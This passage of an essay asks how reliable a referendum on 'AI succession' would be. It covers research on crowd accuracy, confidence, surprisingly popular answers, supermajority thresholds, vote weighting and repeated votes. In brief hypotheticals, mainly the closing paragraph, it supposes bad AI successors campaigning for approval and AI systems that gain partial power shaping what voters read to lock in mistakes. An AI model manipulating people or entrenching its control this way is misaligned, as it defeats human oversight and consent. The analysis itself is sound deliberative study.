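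It is harder to decide which questions count as the same kind as the one to be voted on. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) describes a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, in which people answered two-option general-knowledge questions. They were right 52.9 per cent of the time on questions that the researchers had picked informally, and 71.7 per cent of the time on questions drawn at random from a defined class. Two similar comparisons found gaps of 19 and 13 percentage points. The gaps came from how the questions were chosen rather than from people's ability, since researchers who write quizzes favour difficult or misleading questions, while a random draw produces mostly ordinary ones.

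Koriat thinks people do well on ordinary questions because evolution and learning have adapted them to their surroundings. He challenges readers to assemble a large set of almanac questions on which people do reliably worse than chance, and clearly expects them to struggle. This is reassuring about most questions, but not about AI succession, because people have had no chance to adapt to AI successors. A good record on the areas of European countries is therefore no evidence of how well people would vote on AI succession.

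Earlier votes on new technologies, transfers of power or moral reforms might be a closer comparison. Each class would give a different record, and random sampling cannot determine which class succession belongs to.

Moral reforms are also hard to use as tests, because someone has to decide which answer was right. In 1959, Swiss men rejected votes for women in national elections by about two to one, and in 1971 they accepted them by a similar margin. If the 1971 answer was right, the voters' competence on the same question rose from about a third to about two thirds in twelve years. Hardly anyone now doubts that it was right. But on less clear-cut reforms, the answer counted as right would largely be what most people think today, so the test would assume that today's majority is competent. Past voters would also probably look worse than they were, because people best remember the questions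 on which majorities later changed their minds.

### Facts that bear on the ballot

Officials could instead test what voters know. A ballot on succession would involve many checkable claims, such as whether people could still switch the successors off, what would happen to those alive at the time, and how often the proposed systems make false statements. Officials could survey voters on these facts without a precedent and without knowing the answer to the ballot question.

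A low score on a knowledge test does not prove that competence is below one half, because a factual mistake lowers competence only if it changes votes. Suppose that 40 per cent of voters know a crucial fact and vote correctly with probability 0.8, while the rest vote correctly with probability 0.3. Average competence is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. If slightly fewer voters knew the fact, a large electorate would almost certainly be wrong. But nobody can measure these two probabilities without already knowing which vote is correct.

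Officials can partly avoid this difficulty by asking voters what their votes depend on. For example, 60 per cent of the electorate might intend to approve, and half of them might say they would refuse if the change were irreversible. If it is irreversible but they believe it is not, 30 per cent of the electorate are about to vote against their own stated wishes, and approval would fall to 30 per cent if they learned the truth. Officials can then identify a mistake by the voters' own standard, whether or not succession is good.

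The test works only for established facts. Voters might care most about whether the successors would have feelings, and a survey cannot score their answers to that question. Campaigners would also fight over which facts to include, since a questionnaire that covers only reassuring facts would make approving voters look well informed. And voters can know every fact tested and still draw the wrong conclusion. A good score is therefore weak evidence of competence, but widespread error about something that voters call decisive is a strong warning sign of low competence.

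### What better-informed voters would choose

Political scientists have also estimated how opinion would change if everyone knew more. Scott Althaus did this in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), using American surveys that measure both people's opinions and their knowledge of basic political facts. He estimated how opinion varies with knowledge among people with similar characteristics, such as income, education and party. He then predicted what each respondent would think with the same characteristics but the highest knowledge score, and averaged the predictions.

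An invented example shows the arithmetic. Half of a country's voters live in the countryside and half in towns, and one in five in each group is well informed about a proposed dam:

| | Support among the well informed | Support among the rest | Actual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside | 30% | 60% | 54% |
| Towns | 50% | 70% | 66% |
| Whole country | 40% | 65% | 60% |

A referendum would approve the dam with 60 per cent of the vote, but an estimated 40 per cent of a fully informed electorate would support it. Althaus found gaps between actual and informed opinion on many real questions, and in some cases the informed majority took the opposite side.

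This method's weakness is that it compares different people. Someone who knows a lot about AI may have learned it because they already liked AI, and adjusting for income or party does not remove that difference. Martin Gilens avoided this problem with a survey experiment in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001). He gave randomly chosen respondents a relevant fact, for example that foreign aid takes less than one cent of every dollar the US government spends. These respondents were less inclined to cut foreign aid than those who had not been given the fact. Because respondents were chosen at random, the fact itself must have caused the difference. Gilens also found that people who know a lot about politics in general often lack the facts relevant to a particular policy, so a general knowledge score can miss this ignorance.

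Both methods show which way information moves opinion, but not whether that is the right way. When policy L was correct, Cato's voters, whose evidence was accurate but lopsided, did worse than people who guessed. Someone can also mislead people by choosing which true facts to tell them. A survey that told people only how much AI systems had improved, for example, would raise approval without stating anything false.

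The people who know most about AI are not a neutral standard either, because many of them build it and depend on it for their income or reputation. On succession, the most useful evidence would come from experiments like Gilens's that give voters accurate information chosen by both sides. If the information moved approval across 50%, the referendum result would depend on what voters happened to have heard by polling day. If approval did not move, voters might be right, or they might share a mistake that the information did not address.

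### How sure voters are

An electorate that felt sure of its answer might seem safer than one that was guessing, and Koriat accepts that on most quizzes people are more confident when they are right. But he noticed that on most quizzes the right answer is also the popular one. To separate the two, Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, gave 41 students at the University of Haifa 105 questions with two options each, many of which he expected to mislead them. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50 to 100 per cent. On 35 questions a clear majority chose correctly, and on 13 a clear majority chose wrongly:

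| | Clear majority right | Clear majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were correct | 77.8% | 22.9% |
| Average confidence | 80.6% | 69.2% |
| Correlation between confidence and being right | 0.47 | −0.24 |

The negative correlation means that students who gave the right answer to a misleading question tended to be less sure than those who gave the wrong one. The pattern was the same in the halves of the group with higher and lower overall scores, so general knowledge did not prevent it.

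In this experiment, average confidence was about 11 points lower on the misleading questions, but the majorities on those questions also tended to be smaller. In a later experiment with 120 students, Koriat compared 62 questions that most people got right with 62 that most people got wrong, roughly matched for the size of the majority. Accuracy was 68.6 per cent on the first set and 31.0 per cent on the second, but average confidence was 70.0 and 69.8 per cent, so it would not have helped to tell the two sets apart.

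Koriat's explanation for this is that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, and are confident if most of these support the same answer. People with a shared background draw on much the same considerations, so the answer these favour will be both popular and confidently held, whether or not it is true. He found the same reversal in 16 experiments on subjects including geography, memory for sentences and judgements of line length.

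Deferring to the most confident person can make a group less accurate. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat paired participants after they had answered and took the more confident one's answer. On line and area comparisons that most people got right, that answer was correct 85.9 per cent of the time, against 82.5 for the more accurate member of each pair. On comparisons that most people got wrong, it was correct 19.9 per cent of the time, worse than either member alone, and the less confident person's answer would have been right 31.9 per cent of the time. Koriat's example is that if two people disagree about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, the surer one is probably right, but if they disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the surer one is probably wrong.

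Weighting votes by confidence helps only on tasks where confident people are usually right. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* reports an experiment in which weighting each vote by the voter's confidence gave the correct decision in 76.2 per cent of trials, compared with 66.7 per cent for a simple majority. Real discussion groups also reached 76.2 per cent. The comparison involved only seven groups.

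There is little reason to expect voters' confidence to track their accuracy on AI succession. According to Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz (2016), one long-standing theory holds that people look to others to validate their beliefs when they lack an objective criterion of truth. Nobody could show voters the correct answer, so their confidence would largely reflect how common their opinion was. High confidence should therefore not reassure officials. Confidence close to 50 per cent would be more informative, because a small shared bias or a late campaign could easily sway voters who are nearly guessing.

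### Agreement with other judges

Hospitals often want to know which doctors diagnose best but have no reliable record of who was right. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) propose choosing those who agree most often with their colleagues, in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*. If a group's average competence is known to be above one half, agreement can show which members are better, but it cannot show whether the average is above one half.

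Suppose a judge with competence $p_i$ decides the same cases as a colleague with competence *p*, independently. They agree with probability $p_ip+(1-p_i)(1-p)$. A second judge with competence $p_j$ therefore agrees with the colleague more often than the first by

$$(p_j-p_i)(2p-1)$$

If a colleague's competence *p* is above one half, the better of two judges agrees with that colleague more often. For example, judges with competences of 0.8 and 0.6 agree with a colleague at 0.7 on 62 and 54 per cent of cases respectively. If the colleague's competence is 0.3, the figures are 38 and 46 per cent, so the worse judge looks better. The same holds for average agreement with a whole group, with the average competence of the other members in place of *p*.

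Kurvers and colleagues tested the idea on four sets of decisions whose correct answers they knew:

| Decisions | Judges | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer screening | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer diagnosis | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Political forecasts | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

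About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify the good judges. Good judges made similar decisions, while poor judges were wrong in many different ways. But agreement was linked to accuracy only on cases that most judges got right, and not on the others, which Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked".

This test assumes that people beat chance, which is what officials would want to learn about an electorate. Kurvers and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for judges making most two-way decisions, and it suits dermatologists with at least five years' experience. For AI succession, the test might help to choose members of an expert panel, but only once there was other evidence that the candidates beat chance. Kurvers and colleagues also warn that the link between agreement and accuracy can break down when some subgroups are more closely correlated than others. Supporters of a large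 political party who all follow the same leader would agree with many people and so look like experts.

Agreement data could still reveal a dangerous split, in which two camps of voters give opposite answers to nearly every question about AI. The camps could not both have competence well above one half, just as the two parties in Estlund's Congress could not. The outcome of the referendum would then depend on which camp was larger.

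### Answers more popular than people predict

Prelec and colleagues ask each person to answer a question and to predict what share of other people will give each answer. Their method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted. It can overturn a majority and requires no record of people's past performance.

Predictions can separate their two questions about state capitals, Philadelphia (where "yes" is wrong) and Columbia (where it is right), which votes and confidence could not. People who say "yes" to Philadelphia are two-thirds sure of it. If they are right, they expect 20/21 of people to say "yes", because hardly anyone would have evidence against it. If they are wrong, they expect 2/3. They therefore predict

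$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac13\times\tfrac23=\tfrac67$$

The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" predicted by those who say "yes" | 86% | 50% |
| Share of "yes" predicted by those who say "no" | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Actual share of "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

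Because nobody is certain whether "yes" is correct, everyone predicts a share of "yes" answers between the share expected if "yes" is correct and the share expected if it is not. The actual share is at one end of that range. If it is at the lower end, fewer people say "yes" than predicted, and "no" is correct. The argument requires only that "yes" be more common when it is correct than when it is not, and that people know roughly how common it would be in each case.

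Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which people also rated their confidence, it made 24.2 per cent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The art results show how it can correct an overcautious majority. For a work worth $100,000, a typical art professional had a 30 per cent chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the majority vote counted this shared knowledge again with every ballot. The method in effect reduced the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50 per cent to about 25.

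The method reduced errors by 48 per cent on state capitals but by only 14 per cent on general knowledge. The general-knowledge participants mostly predicted that others would split between 40 and 60 per cent, which makes the method nearly equivalent to a majority vote. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) used it to predict football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections in three preregistered studies. It did only slightly better than other methods when they applied it to people whose expertise they had tested.

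The method can overturn a majority only if some people have better evidence and realise that most others lack it. People who knew that Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg also knew that Philadelphia is the obvious guess, so they expected to be outnumbered. If they had instead assumed that nearly everyone knew about Harrisburg, and had predicted that fewer than 29 per cent would say "yes", the average prediction would have been below 67 per cent and the method would have selected Philadelphia. If no one had known about Harrisburg, there would have been no better evidence to use. Prelec and colleagues say that the method gives the answer best supported by the available evidence, which may be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

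In principle, the method suits a vote on AI succession better than the other tests. In the earlier example, 45 per cent of voters would approve if succession were right and 10 per cent if it were wrong, so a majority refuses either way. If voters knew those two rates, their predictions of the approval rate would fall between them, and an actual approval of 45 per cent would be higher than predicted. Officials could then tell, without a precedent or an answer key, that the majority was mistaken.

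But voters do not know those rates. Most would take their predictions from published polls, which would remove the gap between predicted and actual support. Others would misjudge how common an unpopular opinion is. If 12.5 per cent approved and people guessed 5, approval would be surprisingly popular for reasons unrelated to its merits. Belief in a flat Earth would be surprisingly popular too if it were more common than people guessed. And if bad successors won more approval than good ones, the method would tend to select the wrong answer whether the successor was good or bad.

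People could also manipulate the result by predicting a low share of votes for the option they want to win, as Prelec and colleagues note. They suggest rewarding accurate predictions, which can be checked against the actual votes without knowing the correct answer. Such rewards would have to be large to outweigh a voter's interest in the future of humanity. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) treats the original method as suited to people who do not act strategically, and proposes a mechanism for those who do.

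### Results that should postpone a vote on AI succession

A wrongful approval of succession could be permanent, while a postponed vote can take place later. Officials could therefore reasonably act on a warning that falls well short of proof, especially when polls suggest that approval is likely. Ranked by how much weight they deserve for this vote, the tests and their warnings are:

| Rank | Test | Result that would be a reason to postpone |
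|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts that bear on the ballot | Enough voters to change the outcome are wrong about something they call decisive |
| 2 | Informed opinion | Accurate information from both sides moves approval across one half |
| 3 | Surprisingly popular answer | Approval leads, but refusal is surprisingly popular in several separate samples |
| 4 | Past questions | Majorities were wrong on more than about one comparable question in ten |
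| 5 | Confidence | Most voters are close to guessing, or a campaign has made them surer but no better informed |
| 6 | Agreement | Voters form two opposed camps, with no evidence about which is more reliable |

The test of facts comes first because it can find mistakes that voters would want to correct, even if nobody knows whether succession is right. The experiments with balanced information come second because they show whether the outcome would hold if voters learned more, though learning can mislead people. The surprisingly popular method would rank higher if voters had good reasons for their predictions of each other's votes. Confidence and agreement rank last because both can be high when a whole population is wrong.

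The threshold for past questions comes from the earlier example, in which voters should approve only if they are more than 90 per cent sure. A record that meets this standard would be hard to find. Even if majorities err one time in ten, they have a chance of more than 5 per cent of getting 28 comparable votes in a row right. Humanity has probably held fewer than 28 votes that resemble this one.

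False alarms would be common if officials treated any single warning as a veto. If each of the six tests gave a false warning before one sound vote in ten, independently of the others, at least one test would give a warning before 47 per cent of sound votes. Officials could reduce this problem by requiring a second, separate survey to confirm a warning, and by publishing the criteria for a warning before polls showed which side was ahead. Otherwise, supporters could dismiss a bad result as a false alarm, and opponents could keep testing until they got a warning.

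## Voting rules for an electorate that may be below one half

Officials have to choose a voting rule even if the tests leave them unsure whether voters' average competence is above or below one half. Some rules limit the damage that a misled electorate can do, though none makes voters better informed.

### Coins, single ballots and small panels

A very large electorate voting by simple majority is right unless the question is misleading. A coin toss is right half the time, so it beats a mass vote only if more than half of the questions are misleading. For a single voter or a small panel drawn by lot, the comparison also depends on how competent voters are on each kind of question. Galesic's estimates for elections, 0.88 on easy ones and 0.34 on difficult ones, give these results:

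| Method | Right on an easy question | Right on a difficult question | Beats a mass vote if the share of difficult questions exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| One random voter | 0.88 | 0.34 | 26% |
| Random panel of five | 0.986 | 0.220 | 6% |
| Random panel of fifteen | 0.9999 | 0.098 | 0.1% |
| Mass vote | 1 | 0 | |

A panel of fifteen is almost never wrong on an easy question and is right on one difficult question in ten, so it beats a mass vote even if difficult questions are rare, but the gain is small. If a fifth of the questions are difficult, a mass vote is right 80 per cent of the time, a panel of fifteen 82 per cent and a panel of five 83 per cent.

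Panels do badly when voters are barely competent on easy questions and badly wrong on difficult ones. If each voter's competence is 0.55 on easy questions and 0.1 on difficult ones, a panel of five errs on 41 per cent of the easy questions and is right on fewer than 1 per cent of the difficult ones. It beats a mass vote only if more than about 98 per cent of the questions are difficult.

These comparisons treat all mistakes as equally bad, which is a poor assumption when one of them is irreversible. A coin toss would approve AI succession half the time, whether or not succession was right. At the current approval rate of about 12.5 per cent, one random voter would approve it one time in eight and a panel of five about one time in sixty, while a mass vote would almost never do so. If a campaign raised approval of a bad successor to 55 per cent, a mass vote would approve it almost every time,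 the panel 59 per cent of the time and the random voter 55 per cent. Drawing lots would still approve the bad successor more often than not, and at today's approval rate it would add a risk of approval that a mass vote almost entirely avoids.

A panel has one advantage that this calculation leaves out, because its members could spend months hearing evidence and eight billion people could not. Like any deliberation, this would raise their competence only if the evidence they heard favoured the truth.

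### Larger majorities

Condorcet considered requiring larger majorities for grave decisions, and Rousseau thought that the more serious a matter is, the closer the winning opinion should come to unanimity. List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, gives modern examples. Three quarters of the US states must ratify a constitutional amendment, and changes to Germany's Basic Law need two thirds of both chambers of parliament. He studies rules under which a change needs at least a share *q* of the votes to pass. Such a rule lets any minority larger than 1 − *q* block a change. It also makes wrongful approvals rarer but may make wrongful refusals more common.

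In a large electorate, the share of votes for a change is almost exactly the approval rate. A wrong change therefore passes only if its approval rate exceeds *q*, and a right change passes only if its own approval rate does. Two cases show when a higher threshold helps:

| Share required | Wrong change has 55% approval, right change 70% | Wrong change has 70% approval, right change 55% |
|---|---|---|
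| More than half | Both pass | Both pass |
| 60% | Only the right change passes | Only the wrong change passes |
| Two thirds | Only the right change passes | Only the wrong change passes |
| Three quarters | Neither passes | Neither passes |

In the first case, voters can tell a right change from a wrong one but approve too readily, and any threshold between 55 and 70 per cent corrects for that. In the second, a wrong change is more popular than a right one, perhaps because bad successors campaign harder. No threshold can then pass the right change and stop the wrong one, and a 60 per cent rule passes only the wrong one. A three-quarters rule blocks both, which is better than passing the wrong one when an approval is irreversible.

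Officials could separate the two changes in the second case only with a rule that passes a change when approval is between 50 and 60 per cent and rejects it above that. Rules that reject a change for having too much support are sometimes the best available. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, imagine three judges, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. A unanimous verdict must therefore be wrong. If each of the other two judges is right with probability 0.9, following two-to-one majorities but overturning unanimous verdicts is right with probability 0.82, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary majority. In a referendum, supporters of a very popular change could defeat such a rule by asking some of their voters to stay at home.

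Since officials do not know the approval rates, they have to weigh two effects. Raising the threshold can reduce both the chance that a wrong change passes and the chance that a right one does, and it cannot increase either. Suppose a change is as likely to be right as wrong, and a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If moving from one half to two thirds would cut the chance that a wrong change passes by 10 percentage points, the move is worthwhile unless it cuts the chance that a right one passes by more than 90 percentage points.

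### Why the threshold should be a percentage

Shapley and Grofman note that a change needs more than a bare majority if people think beforehand that it is less likely to be right, or less desirable, than the status quo. But if officials knew that every voter had a competence of 0.6, very few extra votes would be needed. Each vote of the lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. When a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the odds must exceed nine to one, so a lead of six votes is enough if the change was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand. Even if it had only one chance in a hundred of being right, a lead of 17 would be enough. In a national electorate, the severity of a mistake therefore cannot by itself justify a two-thirds rule, which has to be justified by doubt about the voters' competence.

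List reaches a similar conclusion about Condorcet's model. If competence is above one half and does not depend on the group's size, a rule that requires a fixed lead for change becomes reliable as the electorate grows, whether the proposed change is right or wrong. A two-thirds rule still blocks right changes unless competence is above two thirds. List found that the percentage split would measure a decision's reliability only if competence fell in a particular way as the group grew. Competence of 0.6 in a jury of 12, for example, would have to fall to about 0.501 in a jury of 1,000, and the favourable jury theorem would then fail.

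Requiring a fixed lead gives almost no protection against a misled electorate, though. Among 100 million voters, an approval rate of 50.01 per cent produces a lead of 20,000 votes. If officials fear that a false belief or a campaign has pushed approval of a wrong change a few points above one half, they need a required lead that grows in proportion to the electorate.

Fey (2001), in *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules*, examines rules under which either option needs a share *q* of the votes to win, so a vote can end without a decision. He proves that a large electorate almost certainly makes the correct choice if average competence is above *q*, and almost certainly fails to make it if average competence is below *q*. The theorem holds only for large groups. Under a two-thirds rule, 100 voters of competence 0.673 choose correctly with probability 0.575, less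 often than any one of them would alone.

Fey's result means that an average competence of 0.6 is too low when the right option needs two thirds of the votes. But the wrong option also needs two thirds, which it gets only if average competence is below one third. If average competence is between one third and two thirds, a large electorate makes no decision. Fey treats this as being as bad as a wrong decision, but notes that if it is less bad, choosing the threshold *q* involves a trade-off, because a higher *q* makes both correct and incorrect decisions rarer. In a vote on AI succession, making no decision would leave humans in charge, as a refusal would, so only approval needs the higher threshold.

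Strategic voting can weaken the protection that a high threshold gives. List cites a model of juries by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which a unanimity requirement leads to more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than several less demanding rules. Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict, so jurors with doubts may vote "guilty" because they assume the others have good evidence. In an electorate of millions, few people would reason this way, but a high threshold could still make voters careless about approving a change they expect others to stop.

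Supporters who choose the date of a referendum can also wait longer. If approval of succession rose as fast as liberal Americans' concern about extinction did, it would reach one half in about six years and two thirds within another three years.

### Weighting votes by competence

If officials knew how competent each voter was, they could do better than any rule that counts votes equally. For independent voters, the best weights are the log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) weights described earlier, because each vote multiplies the odds in favour of an option by *p*/(1 − *p*), and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. Shapley and Grofman credit the proof to Shapley's 1979 work and refer readers to *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush.

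Shapley and Grofman apply this to a group with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the best members alone is right with probability 0.9, and a simple majority of the five is right with probability 0.877. The best weights are about 2.20 for each strong member and 0.41 for each weak one. With these weights, the two strong members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they disagree. This raises the probability of a correct decision to 0.927.

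Voters with competence below one half get negative weights. A voter with a competence of 0.3 has a weight of −0.85, the opposite of the weight at 0.7, because a voter who is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time. Suppose half of the voters have a competence of 0.7 and the other half 0.2. Average competence is 0.45, so a large electorate is almost certainly wrong under simple majority. With the best weights, 0.85 and −1.39, it is almost certainly right.

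This works only while the second group does not know how its votes are weighted. Voters who learned that officials were counting their ballots backwards would vote for the option they opposed. Officials would reverse those votes, so the voters' mistaken opinions would count at a weight of 1.39, against 0.85 for the competent half, and the electorate would almost certainly be wrong again. If officials responded by making the weights positive, these voters would return to voting sincerely. Only a weight of zero gives them no reason to change their votes, which amounts to taking the vote away.

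Romaniega Sancho avoids this with weights that run from 1 to some maximum *W*, so that nobody loses a vote. A voter's weight is

$$1+(W-1)\,p^{k}$$

plus a random measurement error, where a larger *k* concentrates the extra weight on the most competent. He proved that if some share of the voters have a competence above one half, the majority almost surely becomes reliable for a suitable *k*, provided that *W* is large enough and the errors are small enough by comparison. This holds even when average competence is far below one half.

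In the example above, *k* = 1 and *W* = 3 are enough to make a large electorate right, with voters at 0.7 getting 2.4 votes each and those at 0.2 getting 1.4. If only a tenth of voters have a competence of 0.7 and the rest have 0.4, no *W* works with *k* = 1. With *k* = 3, the maximum weight *W* has to be about 65, which gives each voter at 0.7 about 23 votes and everyone else about five. Nobody loses a vote under this rule, but most people would probably see little difference between it and taking votes away from the less competent.

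Officials would also have to measure competence on the question at hand, which is hard, as the previous section showed. General ability is a doubtful substitute. Romaniega Sancho describes an experiment in which people with better numerical skills were better at interpreting data about a skin-rash treatment. When the same numbers described a gun-control ban, answers split along party lines, and people with better skills did worse. A later replication also found the partisan effect, but the evidence that numerical skill strengthens it was less clear. If education or intelligence made people more likely to be wrong about AI succession, weighting votes by either would make the electorate less reliable.

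Weighting voters by their agreement with other voters is no better, because on a misleading question it would give more weight to those who made the common mistake.

### Letting only the competent vote

The political philosopher Jason Brennan argues in his book *Against Democracy* for epistocracy, or rule by experts, because he thinks many citizens are too ignorant or biased to vote competently. Restricting the vote works if officials can select people who are above one half on the question. Suppose 40 per cent of the population have a competence of 0.7 and 60 per cent have 0.3, an average of 0.46. If a test admits 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, the average among those admitted is 0.59, and a large electorate is almost certainly right. If it admits 60 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second, the average is 0.478, and the smaller electorate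 is still almost certainly wrong.

The restriction also gives up the advantage of a large electorate. A formula in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) implies that 100 voters with a competence of 0.6 decide about as well as 10,400 with a competence of 0.51. Enough ordinary citizens barely above one half can therefore match a small group of experts, but citizens below one half cannot, however many of them vote.

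Cato replies to Brennan that even rational experts can have competence below one half. Brennan's ideal expert, the "vulcan", seeks out evidence on both sides and believes only as strongly as the evidence allows. The voters in Cato's example with lopsided signals meet that description, yet their competence is 0.3 when policy L is correct, so removing irrational voters would not remove this kind of error. Cato suggests that a similar problem could arise with nuclear power plants. A very strong earthquake within fifty years is extremely unlikely even in a high-risk area, so experts who judged a site by its recent record would usually see nothing to worry about, whether or not it was safe.

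Estlund raises a different objection, that nobody can identify competent voters beyond reasonable doubt, so people denied a vote could rightfully object to being ruled by the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that any proxy for competence may mislead, and that people without a university education might be at least as competent as graduates. For AI succession, the likely experts include the people who build AI systems, who have a stake in the answer.

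For an irreversible change, officials could require approval from both an expert panel and the electorate. Everyone could still vote, and a wrong change would pass only if both groups wrongly approved it. However, a right change would fail if either group rejected it. The protection would also be weak if the experts and the public had learned about the proposed successors from the same companies.

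### Delay and repeated votes

A rule can also require several approvals, held years apart, before an irreversible change takes effect. Refusal needs no such confirmation because voters can reconsider it. An earlier example gave a bad successor a 2 per cent chance of approval at each vote, and a probability of 0.64 of winning at least one of fifty votes. Requiring three approvals in a row changes this a great deal, but the size of the effect depends on whether misled voters stay misled:

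| Rule over fifty votes | Chance that a bad successor wins |
|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 0.64 |
| Three in a row, with mistakes at one vote independent of mistakes at the next | 0.0004 |
| Three in a row, when a misled electorate has an even chance of still being misled at the next vote | About 0.2 |

The two later votes would add nothing if a misled electorate always stayed misled, since a large electorate with the same beliefs gives the same answer each time. The interval between votes therefore has to be long enough for the voters or their beliefs to change. In that time, researchers could study the proposed successors and repeat the tests of competence. If the interval were a generation, new voters would replace much of the electorate.

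Requiring several approvals in a row delays right changes. Suppose the electorate approves a right change with probability 0.8 at each vote, independently, and votes take place every ten years. If one approval is enough, the change comes on average two and a half years after the first vote. If it needs three in a row, the average wait is about 38 years. With an approval probability of one half, the waits are 10 and 130 years.

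How much such a wait matters depends on the change. As explained earlier, it would take little away from the benefits of a good succession, apart from any suffering in the meantime. For most reforms, the delay is much of the harm. Swiss women waited twelve years between the referendum that refused them the vote and the one that granted it in 1971. Men approved the change by only about two to one, so a two-thirds rule would have put the result in doubt, and a rule requiring three approvals would have made women wait longer.

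Repeated votes also protect people only if the last one comes before the irreversible step. For example, a government might hand over some powers to AI systems after the first approval and the rest after the third. By the third vote, those systems could control much of what voters read and hear, and any mistake they encouraged would probably last from one vote to the next.
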